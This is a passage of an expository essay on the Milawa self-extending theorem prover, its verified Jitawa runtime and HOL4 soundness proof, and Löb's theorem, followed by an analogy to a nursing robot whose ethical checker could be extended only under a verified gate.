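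People chose Milawa's ten extensions, using tools that measured which kinds of step took up the most space. Milawa does not invent extensions itself, but its kernel would accept any other checker that came with a fidelity proof, whoever or whatever wrote it.

### Down to the machine code

Everything so far relies on the kernel. In 2009, people had to judge whether it was correct by reading it. They also had to trust the Lisp system that ran it, and the source code of such systems is tens of megabytes. In 2011, Myreen and Davis replaced that system with Jitawa, a smaller one that Magnus Myreen verified with the proof assistant HOL4, as described in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*.

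A verified runtime is especially useful for a program that extends itself. The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the kernel then runs machine code that is supposed to compute the function. John Harrison, who has verified parts of another prover, called this jump "a glaring leap of faith". Milawa's kernel gives the same definition to the logic and to Jitawa, which translates it into machine code on the spot. By 2015, Davis and Myreen had proved in HOL4 that:

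- every statement with a proof in Milawa's logic is true;
- the kernel's code follows that logic, including when it switches checkers;
- Jitawa runs the kernel's code correctly.

Together, these give the top theorem. Whatever input Milawa receives on Jitawa, it either stops with an error message or finishes normally, having printed only true statements as theorems. In particular, it can never prove "true equals false", however anyone uses `switch`.

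A system that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running Milawa through all ten extensions without an error. The size of the system changed over the years:

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 2,000 lines | 2,000 lines | 1,700 lines |
| Verified machine code | none | 7,500 lines | 8,200 lines |
| Unverified wrapper | none | 200 lines of C | 200 lines of C and 200 of assembly |
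| Theorems in the start-up proofs | about 11,600 | about 13,000 | 13,563 |
| Time to check them | 14 to 31 hours on three computers with ordinary Lisp | 16 hours with ordinary Lisp, about eight times as long on Jitawa | 5 days on Jitawa |

The wrapper allocates memory and starts the verified code. The 2009 times come from Davis's thesis defense slides, and that year's theorem count comes from the proof plan.

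The HOL4 proof uncovered two small mistakes in the kernel that many careful readers had missed. One was an omission in a table, and the other allowed definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either.

They also list what a sceptic could still doubt. HOL4 or the computer it ran on may have a fault. Their model of the processor may be wrong, or a real chip may not match it. The operating system may interfere with Milawa's memory. Their definition of "true" may not mean quite what they intended. Milawa and Jitawa together took about four person-years.

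### Why the Löbian obstacle does not stop it

By Löb's theorem, a logic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. Milawa doesn't need to prove statements of this kind, because its fidelity claim is that if X has a level 2 proof, then X has a level 1 proof. The logic can prove this by showing how to rearrange the text of one proof into the other, without establishing whether X is true.

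The kernel does record X as a theorem once the current checker accepts a proof of it, but the program takes this step without deriving it in its logic. Milawa is therefore a working example of the separate rule for successors, and people still have to supply the argument that the logic can be trusted.

That argument has to show more than consistency. Suppose Milawa's logic had the extra axiom "there is a level 1 proof of 0 = 1". By Gödel's second theorem, a false axiom like this need not lead to a contradiction. But anything follows from 0 = 1, so the logic could prove that every statement has a level 1 proof. This would let it prove the fidelity claim even for a checker that accepts everything. The kernel would install that checker and could then print "0 = 1" as a theorem. The guarantee therefore depends on the first part of the HOL4 proof, which shows that the logic proves only true statements.

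HOL4 can prove this because its logic is stronger than Milawa's. Proving the same about HOL4's logic would take an even stronger logic, and Harrison needed an extra axiom to prove higher-order logic consistent. People therefore have to accept some logic without a proof from a stronger one. Kumar (2016) later presented a verified kernel for higher-order logic, designed to run on a verified runtime, so the approach is not limited to weak logics.

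The top theorem also addresses part of Benja Fallenstein's worry about verifying programs that nobody has written yet. It holds for every input, so it covers any checker that anyone might submit, including the millionth in a chain.

### A nursing robot built the same way

Under the 2006 proposal, Ana's robot may give her a drug only after proving that the dose is permissible. Suppose each proof takes hundreds of small steps from the ethical code. The robot could propose a checker with a new rule that replaces those steps, stating that a dose is permissible if the patient has a prescription, has no allergy to the drug and had the last dose at least four hours ago. The gate would install the new checker after a proof that each use of the rule expands into a full proof from the original ethical code.

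This part of Milawa's method carries over directly. The robot would permit only what the code already permitted, and it would reach its verdicts sooner, so fewer duties would go unmet for lack of time.

The fidelity claim is not enough for duties. Davis and Myreen remark that a checker that accepts no proofs would be perfectly safe to install, though useless. An ethical gate would therefore need a second claim, that the successor still recognises every duty that follows from the original code. It would also need a limit on how long this takes. Milawa's higher levels keep all the lower rules, but only for convenience, and the kernel doesn't require it.

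Milawa's property also concerns only symbols. A proof's validity depends only on its text, so Milawa needs no sensors or world model. It accepts new axioms only as definitions, and for an ordinary function it requires a proof that the calculation always finishes. Otherwise, somebody could define f(x) as 1 + f(x), which would make f(0) equal to 1 + f(0) and contradict arithmetic. The robot, however, has to accept new axioms that no calculation can establish, such as "Ana is not allergic to morphine". A fidelity proof could guarantee at most that the successor permits only what the original code would permit given the same beliefs. The hospital would need other evidence that the beliefs are right.

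Many useful improvements would change those beliefs. Suppose the robot proposes new camera software. The closest thing to a fidelity claim is that the new software recognises a person wherever the old software did. A gate could require this, but if the old software mistakes a coat stand for a person, the robot would have to keep stopping for the coat stand. To let the robot correct the mistake, the gate has to use evidence about coat stands from tests on real images, which leaves a small chance of error.

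Milawa's designers also had the advantage that they could define exactly what they wanted. Milawa's logic has 13 rules of inference and 56 basic axioms, which settle what counts as a proof. HOL4 has a separate definition of what makes a formula true, and the soundness theorem connects the two. An ethical code can supply the first kind of definition by settling which actions it permits. It could also define some of its terms as firmly as Milawa defines "level 1". For example, "prescribed" could mean that the hospital's records contain a prescription that nobody has cancelled, although "harm" has no such definition in terms of records. With "prescribed" defined this way, the robot could speed up the software that reads the records but could not start counting cancelled prescriptions.

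The counterpart of the soundness theorem would be a proof that whatever the code permits really is permissible. This requires a definition of "really permissible" that does not come from the code. In the 2006 hospital example, the overseers' ranking of four outcomes served as that definition. Everyone agrees that true does not equal false, but other overseers might rank the outcomes differently.

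Milawa's requirement that extensions add no new conclusions is the hardest condition to carry over to ethics. A mathematician who trusts Milawa's logic loses little by it, but people revise their ethical codes because they want different verdicts. For example, when the smart home would not evacuate at night, the verdict its designers wanted could not be proved from the old code, so a gate like Milawa's would reject the correction.

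The designers would have to change level 1 by a route that the machine cannot use. Every fidelity proof would then refer to a code no longer in force, so the machine would have to start again from level 1 and check new proofs for each extension. Milawa needs five days for this on its verified runtime. A hospital would have to prepare the new version on a separate computer, or let its robots use the slow level 1 checker in the meantime, which would delay some painkillers.
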